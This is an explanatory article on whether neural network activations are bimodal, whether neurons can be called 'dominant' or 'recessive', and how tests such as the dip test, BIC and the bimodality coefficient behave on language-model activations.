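# Bimodal activations in deep neural networks and the division into dominant and recessive neurons

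## Neurons, activations and the meanings of "dominant" and "recessive"

An artificial neural network is a program made of neurons, small computing units arranged in layers. Each layer passes numbers to the next. For every input, each neuron outputs one number, its activation. In a language model, "input" here means one token (a word or a piece of a word) together with the text before it. The distribution of a trained network's activations sometimes has two peaks, one at or near zero and the other well above it. These peaks are called modes, and a distribution with two modes is bimodal.

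"Dominant" and "recessive" are terms from genetics with no standard definition in neural network research and no known originator. "Dominant" could describe strong neurons that contribute most to a network's output, and "recessive" could describe weak ones that contribute little. A bimodal plot of activations can suggest this division, but it isn't enough to show that the two kinds exist, because quite different networks can produce the same plot.

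### What a neuron computes

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a neuron as a unit that receives numbers from several other units and puts out a single number. The computation has two steps, which *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (2021) sets out as a pair of equations. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, they are:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

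y = φ(u + b)

The weights w set how much each input counts and in which direction. Adding the bias b to the weighted sum u gives the pre-activation, u + b, which the activation function φ turns into the activation y. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 has a pre-activation of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 for inputs of 3 and 1, and 2 − 4 − 1 = −3 for inputs of 1 and 4. Training changes the weights and the bias but normally leaves φ alone.

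Antikythera's *Learning* explains that without φ there would be little point in having more than one layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The table below gives five common choices of φ, where z is the pre-activation and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Function | Formula | Range | At z = −2 | At z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
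| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −1 to 1 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 upwards | 0 | 2 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | about −0.17 upwards | −0.05 | 1.95 |
| Swish (or SiLU) | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | about −0.28 upwards | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The neuron in the example would output 4 and 0 if φ were ReLU. ReLU loosely resembles a living neuron, whose firing rate is never negative. GELU and Swish are smooth versions of ReLU that dip slightly below zero before they level off.

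The activation function also determines where inactive neurons appear on a plot. An inactive ReLU neuron outputs exactly 0, while an inactive GELU neuron outputs a small negative number. A tanh neuron at −1 is still active because its output is as large in magnitude as that of a neuron at +1, so a tanh layer with peaks at −1 and +1 has two modes but no inactive group. Liu (2026) points out in *Rethinking Activation Functions* that ReLU, GELU, Swish and sigmoid all give mostly positive outputs, which shifts the average activation away from zero. An average above zero can therefore result from the choice of function and is not evidence of a special kind of neuron.

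### Neurons with a gate

Many language models, Llama and OLMo among them, use SwiGLU, which is more complicated. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe it neuron by neuron. Each neuron has two sets of input weights and computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, a gate value g and an input value v. Its activation is

SwiGLU(g, v) = Swish(g) · v

The neuron multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of weights, by this activation and adds the result to the running state that later layers take as input. Since g and v can each be positive or negative, there are four cases. The last column gives an example of each, using magnitudes of 2 and 3.

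| Gate value g | Input value v | Activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | g = 2, v = 3 gives 5.3 |
| positive | negative | negative | g = 2, v = −3 gives −5.3 |
| negative | positive | negative, usually weak | g = −2, v = 3 gives −0.7 |
| negative | negative | positive, usually weak | g = −2, v = −3 gives 0.7 |

The gate is open when its value is positive, while a negative value lets through at most 28% of v, with the sign reversed. So a strongly negative activation usually comes from an open gate and has a large effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

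This makes it hard to say how often a gated neuron is active. Gerstner and Schütze ran the model OLMo-7B-0424 on about 20 million tokens of text and counted the sign combinations. For one neuron in the last layer, the gate was open and the input value negative in 67.7% of cases, and both were negative in 17.34%. The other two combinations made up the remaining 15%. This neuron is active between 68% and 83% of the time if "active" means that the gate is open, but between 17% and 32% of the time if it means that the final activation is above zero.

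### Three histograms

Once the rule gives each neuron one number per input, anyone drawing a histogram still has to choose what each entry represents.

One option is to plot a single neuron's activations on many inputs. Two peaks then mean that the neuron has two levels, which is within-neuron bimodality. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which presents a method for working out what individual neurons respond to, starts from this type of distribution. It divides the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by their median, and a high ratio marks a neuron that is strong on a few inputs and weak on the rest. The ratio is useful for finding such neurons, but it is not a test for two peaks, because a distribution with one peak and a long tail also has a high ratio.

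Another option is to reduce each neuron to one summary number, so that a layer of 4,000 neurons gives 4,000 entries regardless of the number of inputs. Two peaks then mean two groups of neurons, or between-neuron bimodality. The summary can be the mean activation or the firing rate, which is the share of inputs on which the activation exceeds a stated threshold. Lehmler, Saif-ur-Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Activation Patterns in Artificial Neural Networks by Exploring Stochastic Processes*, computed firing rates for the last hidden layer of small image classifiers. They replaced every activation above 0 with a 1, which gave each neuron a string of ones and zeros similar to the spike trains recorded from living cells. They acknowledge that this discards potentially important information about magnitude, but it also makes the measure less dependent on the activation function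 and the scaling of the inputs.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes each neuron in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct by its mean activation and its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A few "keystone" neurons have a high mean and vary little. The great majority cluster near the origin or vary a lot. The keystone neurons come close to what "dominant" suggests, but they lie in the tail of the plot and don't form a second peak. The measurements come from only four prompts, though these were chosen to be unlike one another.

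The third histogram pools the activations of all neurons on all inputs. It is the easiest to make, but it doesn't show which neuron produced which activation. A small example shows how much this matters. Networks A and B each have one layer of four neurons, and each receives four inputs.

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
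| A2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

Each network produces eight 5s and eight 0s, so the pooled histograms are identical. With a threshold of 2, the neurons' firing rates are 1, 1, 0 and 0 in A and all 0.5 in B. Only A has two groups of neurons, since every neuron in B takes both values and all four are equally active. Plotting the whole layer for a single input does not distinguish the networks either, because on any input both have two neurons at 5 and two at 0.

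The strong neurons in A output 5 for every input, so a larger bias in the next layer would have the same effect. No later layer could tell the four inputs apart in A, but one could in B, where each input produces a different pattern.

Some networks do resemble A. *A balanced memory network* (2007) describes a model of memory in the brain in which neurons form two populations with clearly separate firing rates, "foreground" neurons and much quieter "background" neurons. The split comes from the design. The stored patterns are binary, so every foreground neuron receives the same average input, and the modellers kept the background rate low to increase the network's capacity. They note that experiments on real brains show a much less striking separation. Each stored pattern has its own list of foreground neurons, so a neuron can be in the foreground for one memory and in the background for another.

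### Working definitions

The closest terms to "dominant" and "recessive" are probably "foreground" and "background". Researchers who study neurons in language models use other terms. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) calls a neuron's positive and negative activations its two "poles" and separates strong from weak activations within each. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), sorts a neuron's functions into "modes", which are distinct jobs, not peaks in a histogram. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) also borrows from biology, in this case from Darwin, and treats circuits, which are groups of neurons that work together, as possible units of selection.

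"Dominant" and "recessive" have no established meaning here, so we use working definitions. A neuron is dominant if it is strongly active over a stated set of inputs, and recessive if it is silent or only weakly active over the same inputs. To apply these definitions, we choose a threshold for strong activation and compute each neuron's firing rate. Neurons with rates close to 1, say above 0.9, are dominant, those with rates below 0.1 are recessive, and the rest are neither. A1 and A2 are then dominant, A3 and A4 are recessive, and network B has no neurons of either type.

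Both labels depend on the threshold. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 1 on every input, while neuron Q has an activation of 8 on one input in twenty and 0 on the others. With a threshold of 0.5, P is dominant and Q is recessive. With a threshold of 2, both are recessive, even though Q is far stronger than P when it fires. This matters for language models because Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their downstream influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so neurons like Q could be typical of the important ones.

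Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU but a riskier one for the smooth functions, because treating everything below zero as silent can discard information. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) examines neurons that map quite similar inputs to widely separated outputs, in several families of language model including the GELU model Pythia 1.4B. In Pythia, the unusual structure of these neurons lies mainly in their negative pre-activations, where they would look practically off on a plot, and the models use that region to tell syntactic patterns apart.

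The threshold does not always make much difference. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) tried three ways of splitting images into those that activate a neuron and those that do not, and the results for 29 neurons differed only slightly. However, two of the three defined a strong response the same way, as at least half of the neuron's maximum. They differed in the comparison group, which was either all images below that threshold or only those with exactly zero activation. The result suggests that including weakly activating images in the comparison group matters little, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of changing the threshold for a strong response.

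It is also not obvious that all neurons should share one activation threshold. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) selects the most activated neurons for a word in two ways, by activation size and by activation as a fraction of the neuron's own maximum. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a maximum of 10 ranks above one with an activation of 2 and a maximum of 2 by the first measure, but below it by the second.

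The choice of inputs can matter just as much. Tested only on inputs 1 and 2, network B appears to have a dominant neuron, B1, with a firing rate of 1, and a recessive neuron, B2, with a rate of 0. On inputs 3 and 4, the rates are reversed. Something similar happens in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the neurons in these blocks look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with k-means, a simple clustering method, made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity there came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and warns that the result may not carry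 over.

### What the genetic metaphor adds

In genetics, dominance is a relation between two versions of a gene. A pea plant with one version for purple flowers and one for white has purple flowers, because the dominant purple version masks the recessive white one. The plant still carries the white version, and white flowers can return in offspring that inherit two copies of it.

Using the genetic meaning for neurons makes a much stronger claim than the working definition does. It implies that a quiet neuron has something to contribute, that more active neurons mask it, and that its contribution would appear if they were gone. No histogram can show this. Activity level also has no counterpart in the genetic idea of dominance, since a version of a gene is dominant because of the outcome when both versions are present, and it can be rare. Neurons do not come in natural pairs either, so anyone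 who makes the claim has to say which neuron masks which.

Ablation can test whether one neuron masks another. It replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value, often zero, and measures how much the network's performance drops. If one neuron masks another, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this pattern for pairs of units in a trained classifier and traced it to redundancy, with several units representing the same feature. Two equally active neurons can be redundant in this way, so a test of the genetic metaphor would also have to show that the masked contribution comes from the less active neuron.

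## How to test for two modes, and what the tests show in language models

A histogram can show two peaks by chance, and wide bars can hide two real ones, so it needs a statistical check. Three common checks are Hartigan's dip test, comparing how well one Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve and two fit the data, and the bimodality coefficient. They often disagree because each measures something different. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied several such measures to 22,283 genes, with 200 samples for each. The dip test gave significant evidence against a single peak for 8 genes, while an index that assumes two Gaussians flagged 1,596.

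### Two groups can make one peak

Some of the disagreement is about what "bimodal" means, since data from two groups can still have a single peak. The combined heights of men and women, for example, have one peak because the difference between the two averages is too small relative to the spread within each group.

If two equally large Gaussian groups have the same standard deviation σ, their combined distribution has two peaks only if their means are more than 2σ apart. A Gaussian curve bends downwards within σ of its mean and upwards beyond that. A dip can form halfway between the means only if both curves bend upwards there, so that point must be more than σ from each mean.

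Groups of unequal size have to be further apart than equal ones to produce two peaks. If a neuron is "on" for 10% of inputs, the means of its on and off states must be about 3.3σ apart, and if it is on for 1%, about 4.1σ. With a smaller gap, the on state is only a bulge in the tail, so a neuron that rarely fires can have a real on state without a second mode.

### The dip test

Hartigan and Hartigan introduced the dip test in 1985. It uses the cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the share of values at or below x. If a distribution has one peak, F gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the distance between F and the closest curve G with this shape:

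Dip(F) = min over G of [ max over x of |F(x) − G(x)| ]

For a neuron with only two possible activations, the dip is half the fraction of inputs that produce the rarer one. The dip is 0.25, its largest possible value, if the neuron is on for half of its inputs, and 0.005 if it is on for 1%.

Researchers judge whether a dip is significant by comparing it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform (flat) distribution. This makes the test cautious, because a flat distribution is the one-peaked shape that is easiest to mistake for two peaks. In the gene study, the 5% cut-off for 200 samples was 0.037. If all the genes had had flat distributions, about 1,100 would have exceeded the cut-off by chance, but only 8 did.

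With very large samples, the problem is the opposite. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, point out that the dips expected by chance shrink as the sample grows, so even a trivial irregularity becomes significant. They shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of values, which would put the cut-off for a million tokens at about 0.0005. Di Martino and colleagues propose a standardised score:

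Z-Dip = (Dip − μ) / σ_dip

Here μ and σ_dip are the mean and standard deviation of the dip in uniform samples of size N. They estimated both from 20,000 simulated samples at each of 183 sizes, up to N = 72,000. The score makes samples of different sizes easier to compare, but it still grows with √N when a distribution has more than one peak, even if the extra peak is tiny. For very large datasets, they recommend testing smaller random subsets. The raw dip is also worth reporting because it settles at a fixed value as N grows, which gives a sense of how far the distribution is from having one peak.

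### One Gaussian against two

Another approach is to fit the data with one Gaussian and then with a weighted sum of two, and compare the fits using the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and k is the number of parameters. A single Gaussian has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation. A mixture of two Gaussians has five, because the model also needs the share of the data in one of them. A lower BIC is better. *KitBase Expanded*, a study of rice mutants, counts a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence for two components.

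The penalty for the three extra parameters is 3 ln N, or about 41 for a million activations. The two-Gaussian model can offset this by raising the log-likelihood by only 0.00002 per activation, which it can do for almost any distribution that is not exactly Gaussian. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), which looks for distinct sizes of animal ornaments, warns that a skewed distribution with one peak will generally produce this kind of false positive.

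A symmetric distribution with a sharp peak and long tails can cause the same error. A narrow Gaussian and a wide one with the same centre fit it much better than a single Gaussian does, but their sum has only one peak. Many activations in language models have this shape, so a lower BIC for two Gaussians is weak evidence of two modes unless their means are also far enough apart.

### The bimodality coefficient

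The bimodality coefficient needs only two summary numbers:

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures asymmetry, and kurtosis measures the weight of the tails. A Gaussian has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Many papers report excess kurtosis instead, which is kurtosis minus 3. For a sample of n values, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give the corrected formula, where both statistics include a correction for sample size:

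BC = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Researchers usually read values above 5/9, or about 0.56, as a sign of two modes. The next table shows how unreliable this is.

| Distribution | Peaks | Skewness | Kurtosis | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Uniform | flat | 0 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Gamma with shape 0.5 | 1 | 2.83 | 15 | 0.60 |
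| Standard Gaussian after ReLU | 1 | 1.64 | 5.41 | 0.68 |
| Two equal Gaussians, means 3σ apart | 2 | 0 | 2.04 | 0.49 |
| Two values, one of them on 1% of inputs | 2 | 9.85 | 98.01 | 1 |

The gamma distribution has a single peak at zero and a long tail, but its skewness puts it above the cut-off of 5/9. The two equal Gaussians have two clear peaks but fall below the cut-off, and would exceed it only if their means were more than about 3.7σ apart. Pfister and colleagues show a similar reversal with two histograms of 100 values each, where a skewed distribution with one peak has a higher coefficient than a very similar one with two.

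Any neuron with exactly two activation values has a bimodality coefficient of 1, regardless of how often it takes each value. Such a neuron therefore gets the same score whether it is on for 1% of inputs or for half of them, though its dip statistic would be 0.005 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The coefficient also has no significance test. Pfister and colleagues suggest using it together with the dip test and, if the two measures disagree, looking at skewness and kurtosis separately.

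Kurtosis alone is also unreliable. *Bimodality in pan-cancer proteomics reveals new opportunities for biomarker discovery* left it out of its model because data with one large and one small group often have an excess kurtosis near 0, the value for a Gaussian. For two Gaussians with the same spread, excess kurtosis is exactly 0 when the smaller group contains about 21% of the data, however far apart the peaks are.

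### Spikes at zero, pooling and log scales

ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into exactly 0, so it can create a second peak. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a Gaussian with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which has one peak. After ReLU, 16% of the activations are at 0 and the rest still form a hump around 1. The activations now have two modes, even though the neuron's inputs don't fall into two groups. The dip statistic is about 0.014, which is too small to be significant with 200 inputs but large enough with a few thousand.

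The spike at zero can be very large. *BitSparse* (2026) studied two language models that use the square of ReLU, which is zero wherever ReLU is zero. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.7% of the activations were exactly zero. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. About half is expected before training, when positive and negative pre-activations are about equally common.

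Most current language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that their activations are not strictly zero. The values pile up in a narrow range near zero instead of forming a spike at zero. Testing the pre-activations avoids this pile-up for both ReLU and GELU neurons, because the activation function has not yet squeezed the negative values together.

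Pooling neurons with different activity levels can produce two peaks even if no single neuron has two, as in network A. Pooling Gaussian neurons with the same centre but different standard deviations gives a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian with the same overall variance. If the neurons' variances follow an exponential distribution, the result is exactly a Laplace distribution, which has a pointed peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. A pooled Laplace shape can therefore come from neurons that are all Gaussian.

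Log scales suit quantities that are always positive, such as the lengths of DNA deletions in *KitBase Expanded*. Activations can be zero or negative, so anyone who plots their logarithms has to alter them first. Dropping the zeros removes a ReLU neuron's off state. Adding a small constant such as 0.000001 keeps the zeros but puts them all at −6 on a base-10 scale, far from the other values, which guarantees a separate peak.

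Even without zeros, the number of modes can depend on the scale of the plot. Suppose half of a neuron's activations come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 and half from one with a standard deviation of 1, both centred on 0. An ordinary histogram of the activations has one sharp peak, while a histogram of the logarithm of their magnitudes has two, at magnitudes near 0.01 and 1. Both plots are correct, but a reader would infer a weak mode and a strong one only from the second.

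### Measurements of single neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed early study of individual neurons' distributions. The researchers tested whether models with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, learn the same neurons. They ran five such versions of GPT2-medium on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron, found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it most closely. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with these matches was more than 0.5 above a chance baseline, which they measured by randomly mixing the neurons within a layer.

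Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) in one version of GPT2-medium passed, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. The other neurons usually had pre-activations with a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as a Gaussian does. Gurnee and colleagues did not test for two modes, but these values are evidence against an even split between an off state and an on state, because two equal Gaussians with the same spread have a kurtosis below 2.5 once they are far enough apart to show two peaks.

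Universal neurons, by contrast, had pre-activations that were usually negative but occasionally very positive, which gave them high skewness and kurtosis. One would expect this from a neuron that responds to one specific thing and is otherwise off. The very positive values could form a small second peak or just a long tail, and skewness and kurtosis cannot distinguish the two.

These models are old and use GELU without a gate. For newer gated models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that a neuron's activations have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides. Its example, a neuron from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, has a histogram with a single peak. The neuron's large activations are split about equally between positive and negative, but they form the two tails rather than separate peaks. Multiplication explains much of the shape. A gated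 neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and is small whenever either is small, so values pile up around zero even if neither number has as sharp a peak there.

Pre-activations, the inputs to activation functions, also seem to have one main concentration. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) found that about 65% of each neuron's pre-activations lie within 20% of their total range, and described this as significant skewness. However, a sample of a million values from a Gaussian would give about 67%, because a few extreme values stretch the range. The result makes two equal, widely separated peaks unlikely, but it does not rule out a small second one. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* measured how far each neuron's pre-activations depart from a Gaussian in models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but a large departure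 can come from a long tail as well as from a second peak.

Another way to look for a gap is to measure a neuron's firing rate at several thresholds. If the neuron has clearly separate off and on states, the rate should barely change as the threshold moves between them. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) measured firing rates in the last layer of GPT-2 Small at five thresholds, using 500,000 tokens. The first row below shows the rate for seven usually active neurons, and the second shows the rate for one usually quiet neuron.

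| Threshold | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven usually active neurons | 79.2% | 77.2% | 74.5% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| One usually quiet neuron | 13.1% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 7.9% | 6.2% |

The seven neurons' firing rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. Between 0.01 and 1, each interval's share of activations is roughly proportional to its width, with no sign of a gap. The quiet neuron counts as recessive (a firing rate below 0.1) at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.1. Balogh chose these eight neurons because their firing differed most between two kinds of token, so they are not typical of the layer. Grouping seven neurons could also hide gaps that occur at different activation levels.

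### Measurements of whole layers

Pooled histograms of activations in language models also tend to have one peak. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) plotted values at four points in each of three blocks of Llama-3-8B, and all the distributions had a single peak and a mean of zero. Those at the inputs to the attention and neuron layers looked Gaussian, while those inside the layers looked more like a Laplace distribution. *Expected Attention* (2025) also found that the distributions of values at the input to the neuron layers were mostly single-peaked and nearly Gaussian, with a few extreme outliers.

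*DartQuant* (2025) took 1,000 samples of activations from each of five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The histograms were symmetric around zero apart from a few outliers, and the paper treats them as Laplace distributions. The excess kurtosis ranged from 37 for Llama 3 70B to 245 for Llama 2 70B, compared with 3 for a true Laplace distribution. The tails must therefore be much heavier than a Laplace distribution's, but this does not make the distributions bimodal.

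A forum study from late 2024 fitted a range of curves to the pooled values of the running state after each layer in three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, using sentences on ten subjects in twelve styles or languages. In the Pythia models, the best fit was the logistic distribution, which looks like a Gaussian with somewhat heavier tails, or one of its close relatives 85% of the time. Curves with much heavier tails were the best fit more often in GPT-2 than in Pythia.

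The same study found small side peaks on both sides of the main one, most clearly for Japanese sentences. It found them by smoothing each distribution and running a peak finder with hand-adjusted settings, so the number of peaks depends partly on those choices. Their origin is also uncertain, because the running state is a list of numbers and pooling mixes all the positions in it. A few positions with unusually high or low averages would produce side peaks even if no position had two modes.

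A histogram for a single token avoids mixing inputs but still mixes neurons. *Sliding Networks* (2026) plotted the pre-activations of the 3,072 neurons in each block of a 12-block model, using eight texts and two token positions. The median excess kurtosis over all 192 histograms was 0.51, not far from the Gaussian value of 0. In the first block, however, the distributions were nearly Gaussian before training but later had a skewness between 3.4 and 7.5 and an excess kurtosis between 29 and 79. The block's summary figures, a skewness of 5.5 and an excess kurtosis of 54.8, give a bimodality coefficient of 0.55, almost exactly at the cut-off. A few strongly active neurons would be enough to produce these values, with or without a second peak.

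Averaging each neuron's activations gives a similar result. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, the "keystone" neurons lay in the tail of the distribution of these averages in every type of attention and neuron layer, even after the values were normalised within each layer.

### Where two modes do appear

The clearest cases of two modes come from networks other than language models. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) trained small image classifiers with different activation functions. On handwritten digits, activations in the deeper sigmoid layers had marked peaks around 0 and 1, where the sigmoid saturates. ReLU and linear layers did not show this pattern. The result also depended on the task, since sigmoid activations for a set of colour photographs were concentrated near 0, with a long positive tail.

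Among the language models in the forum study, two main peaks appeared only in the last layer of Pythia-160m, and not in the larger Pythia models. That layer's distribution was almost perfectly symmetric. The histogram pools the whole running state, so it is not evidence that individual neurons switch between two levels.

Comparing different kinds of input gives better evidence for separate levels within a neuron. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, examined Llama-3.2-3B on texts sorted into categories, such as news about sport or business. They use "neuron" to mean a position in the running state. Within one category, a neuron's values were close to Gaussian, with an average skewness near 0 and an average kurtosis between 3.2 and 4.0, depending on the dataset. For the neurons most strongly associated with a category, different categories had different means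 and limited overlap. The overlap was much greater for less relevant neurons.

Haider and colleagues also counted a distribution as practically normal if its cumulative curve stayed within 0.1 of a Gaussian's. Between 91% and almost 100% of neurons passed, but this is a weak test for a single peak. A mixture of two equal Gaussians with means 4σ apart would also pass, with a maximum difference of about 0.099. The kurtosis figures are more informative, because that mixture would have a kurtosis of only 1.7.

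A neuron's activations can separate by language in the same way. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) recorded neurons' gate activations in Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 tokens from each of seven languages. For each pair of languages, it measured the area shared by a neuron's two distributions, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. It then split the languages into the two groups with the least overlap and kept the 1% of neurons with the clearest separation.

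These differences affect the model's predictions. Replacing the activations of neurons linked only to English with their average in the other languages raised the prediction error on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 (in negative log-likelihood per token). Altering English neurons chosen by how often they were active had no measurable effect. However, the method always divides the languages into two groups, and the 1% is a chosen cut-off, so the study does not show how many neurons have two modes. The number of modes can also depend on the text used, since a neuron with separate activation levels for English and Japanese may have two peaks on a mixture of both languages and only one on either alone.

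The claim that activations are "often bimodal" is therefore too strong for language models. It fits some sigmoid networks, and ReLU neurons with a separate hump above zero if the spike at zero counts as a mode. Studies of recent gated models usually find one peak near zero with long tails. That evidence comes mostly from fitted curves, summary statistics and example plots rather than dip tests on every neuron, so the studies could easily have missed a minority of neurons with a small second peak. But where there is no gap between weak and strong activations, there is no natural threshold for calling a neuron dominant or recessive.

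## Why a single neuron has an on state and an off state

A single neuron's activations can have two modes for at least three reasons. Its activation function may map most pre-activations to two narrow ranges. The neuron may detect something that is either present or absent in the input. Or the training loss may be lower when the activations are close to one of two values. If the activation function alone produces the two modes, they are not evidence that the neuron has learned anything.

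### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid is almost flat at both ends. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) calls a neuron saturated when its pre-activation is so extreme that the sigmoid outputs practically 0 or 1. Every pre-activation above 5 gives an activation between 0.993 and 1. Activations can therefore cluster near 0 and 1 even if the pre-activations have a single peak in the middle.

Whether this happens depends on how widely the pre-activations spread. Sansone and De Natale (2017), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Standard Logistic Activations is Feasible*, model the pre-activation z as a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², which is reasonable for a sum of many independent inputs. The activation y then has the density

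p(y) = exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π) · y(1 − y)), where z = ln(y / (1 − y))

The term y(1 − y) is the slope of the sigmoid at z. Where the slope is small, many pre-activations give nearly the same activation, so dividing by the slope raises the density.

With μ = 0, moving away from z = 0 has two opposing effects. The Gaussian gets lower, which reduces the density, and the sigmoid gets flatter, which increases it. Taking the logarithm of p and differentiating with respect to z shows which effect is stronger:

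d(ln p)/dz = tanh(z/2) − z/σ²

Near z = 0, tanh(z/2) is about z/2, so the right-hand side is about z(1/2 − 1/σ²). If σ² is at most 2, the density falls on both sides of y = 0.5 and there is one peak. If σ² is greater than 2, the density first rises on both sides, then falls further out because tanh never exceeds 1 while z/σ² keeps growing. This gives one peak on each side of 0.5.

| Variance of pre-activation | Peaks at | Peak height relative to the density at 0.5 | Activations within 0.1 of 0 or 1 |
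|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.5 | 0.14 and 0.86 | 1.07 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 1.9 | 27% |
| 9 | 0.0001 and 0.9999 | 23 | 46% |

With a variance of 4, the distribution has two clear peaks, almost at 0 and 1, but 73% of the activations are between 0.1 and 0.9.

Tanh has the same shape as the sigmoid but is steeper, since tanh(z) = 2 · sigmoid(2z) − 1. Doubling the pre-activation multiplies its variance by four, so the variance threshold for two peaks is 1/2 for tanh, compared with 2 for the sigmoid.

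A neuron can cross either threshold without useful weights. For independent inputs, the variance of the pre-activation is the sum of each squared weight times the variance of its input. If a sigmoid neuron has 100 inputs of variance 1 and weights of ±0.1, its pre-activation variance is 1 and its activation distribution has one peak. With weights of ±0.2, the variance is 4 and the distribution has two peaks, even if the signs of the weights are random.

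Whether the neuron has two peaks also depends on the mean. With a variance of 4, it has two only if the mean is within about 1.07 of zero, and with a variance of 9, within about 5.2. Outside these ranges, the neuron has a single peak towards one end.

Sansone and De Natale looked for starting weights that let a sigmoid neuron pass on as much information as possible. They found that the neuron's input should have a mean of 0 and a variance of π/2, or about 1.57, which is below the threshold of 2 for two peaks in its output. They advise against holding neurons to these values during training, because each would stay in the nearly straight part of its sigmoid and the network could compute little more than a linear function. As training increases the weights, the variance can pass 2 and produce a second peak.

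### ReLU, GELU and Swish

ReLU is flat only below zero, so it creates a spike at only one end of the activation histogram, at 0. If the pre-activation is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a fraction Φ(−μ/σ) of the activations are exactly 0, and the rest follow the part of the Gaussian above zero. That part contains the Gaussian's peak only if μ is positive. Otherwise the density decreases from zero upward, and the histogram has a spike and a tail.

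| Mean of pre-activation | Activations at 0 | Second peak | Its height relative to the density just above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1σ | 84% | none | – |
| 0 | 50% | none | – |
| 0.5σ | 31% | at 0.5σ | 1.13 |
| 1σ | 16% | at 1σ | 1.65 |
| 2σ | 2% | at 2σ | 7.4 |

Gaussian pre-activations passed through a ReLU can't produce both a large spike at zero and a clear hump above it. Raising the mean makes the hump more distinct but leaves fewer activations at zero. If a ReLU neuron is off for half of its inputs and also has a clear hump well above zero, its pre-activations are not Gaussian, and something other than the ReLU is contributing to the two states.

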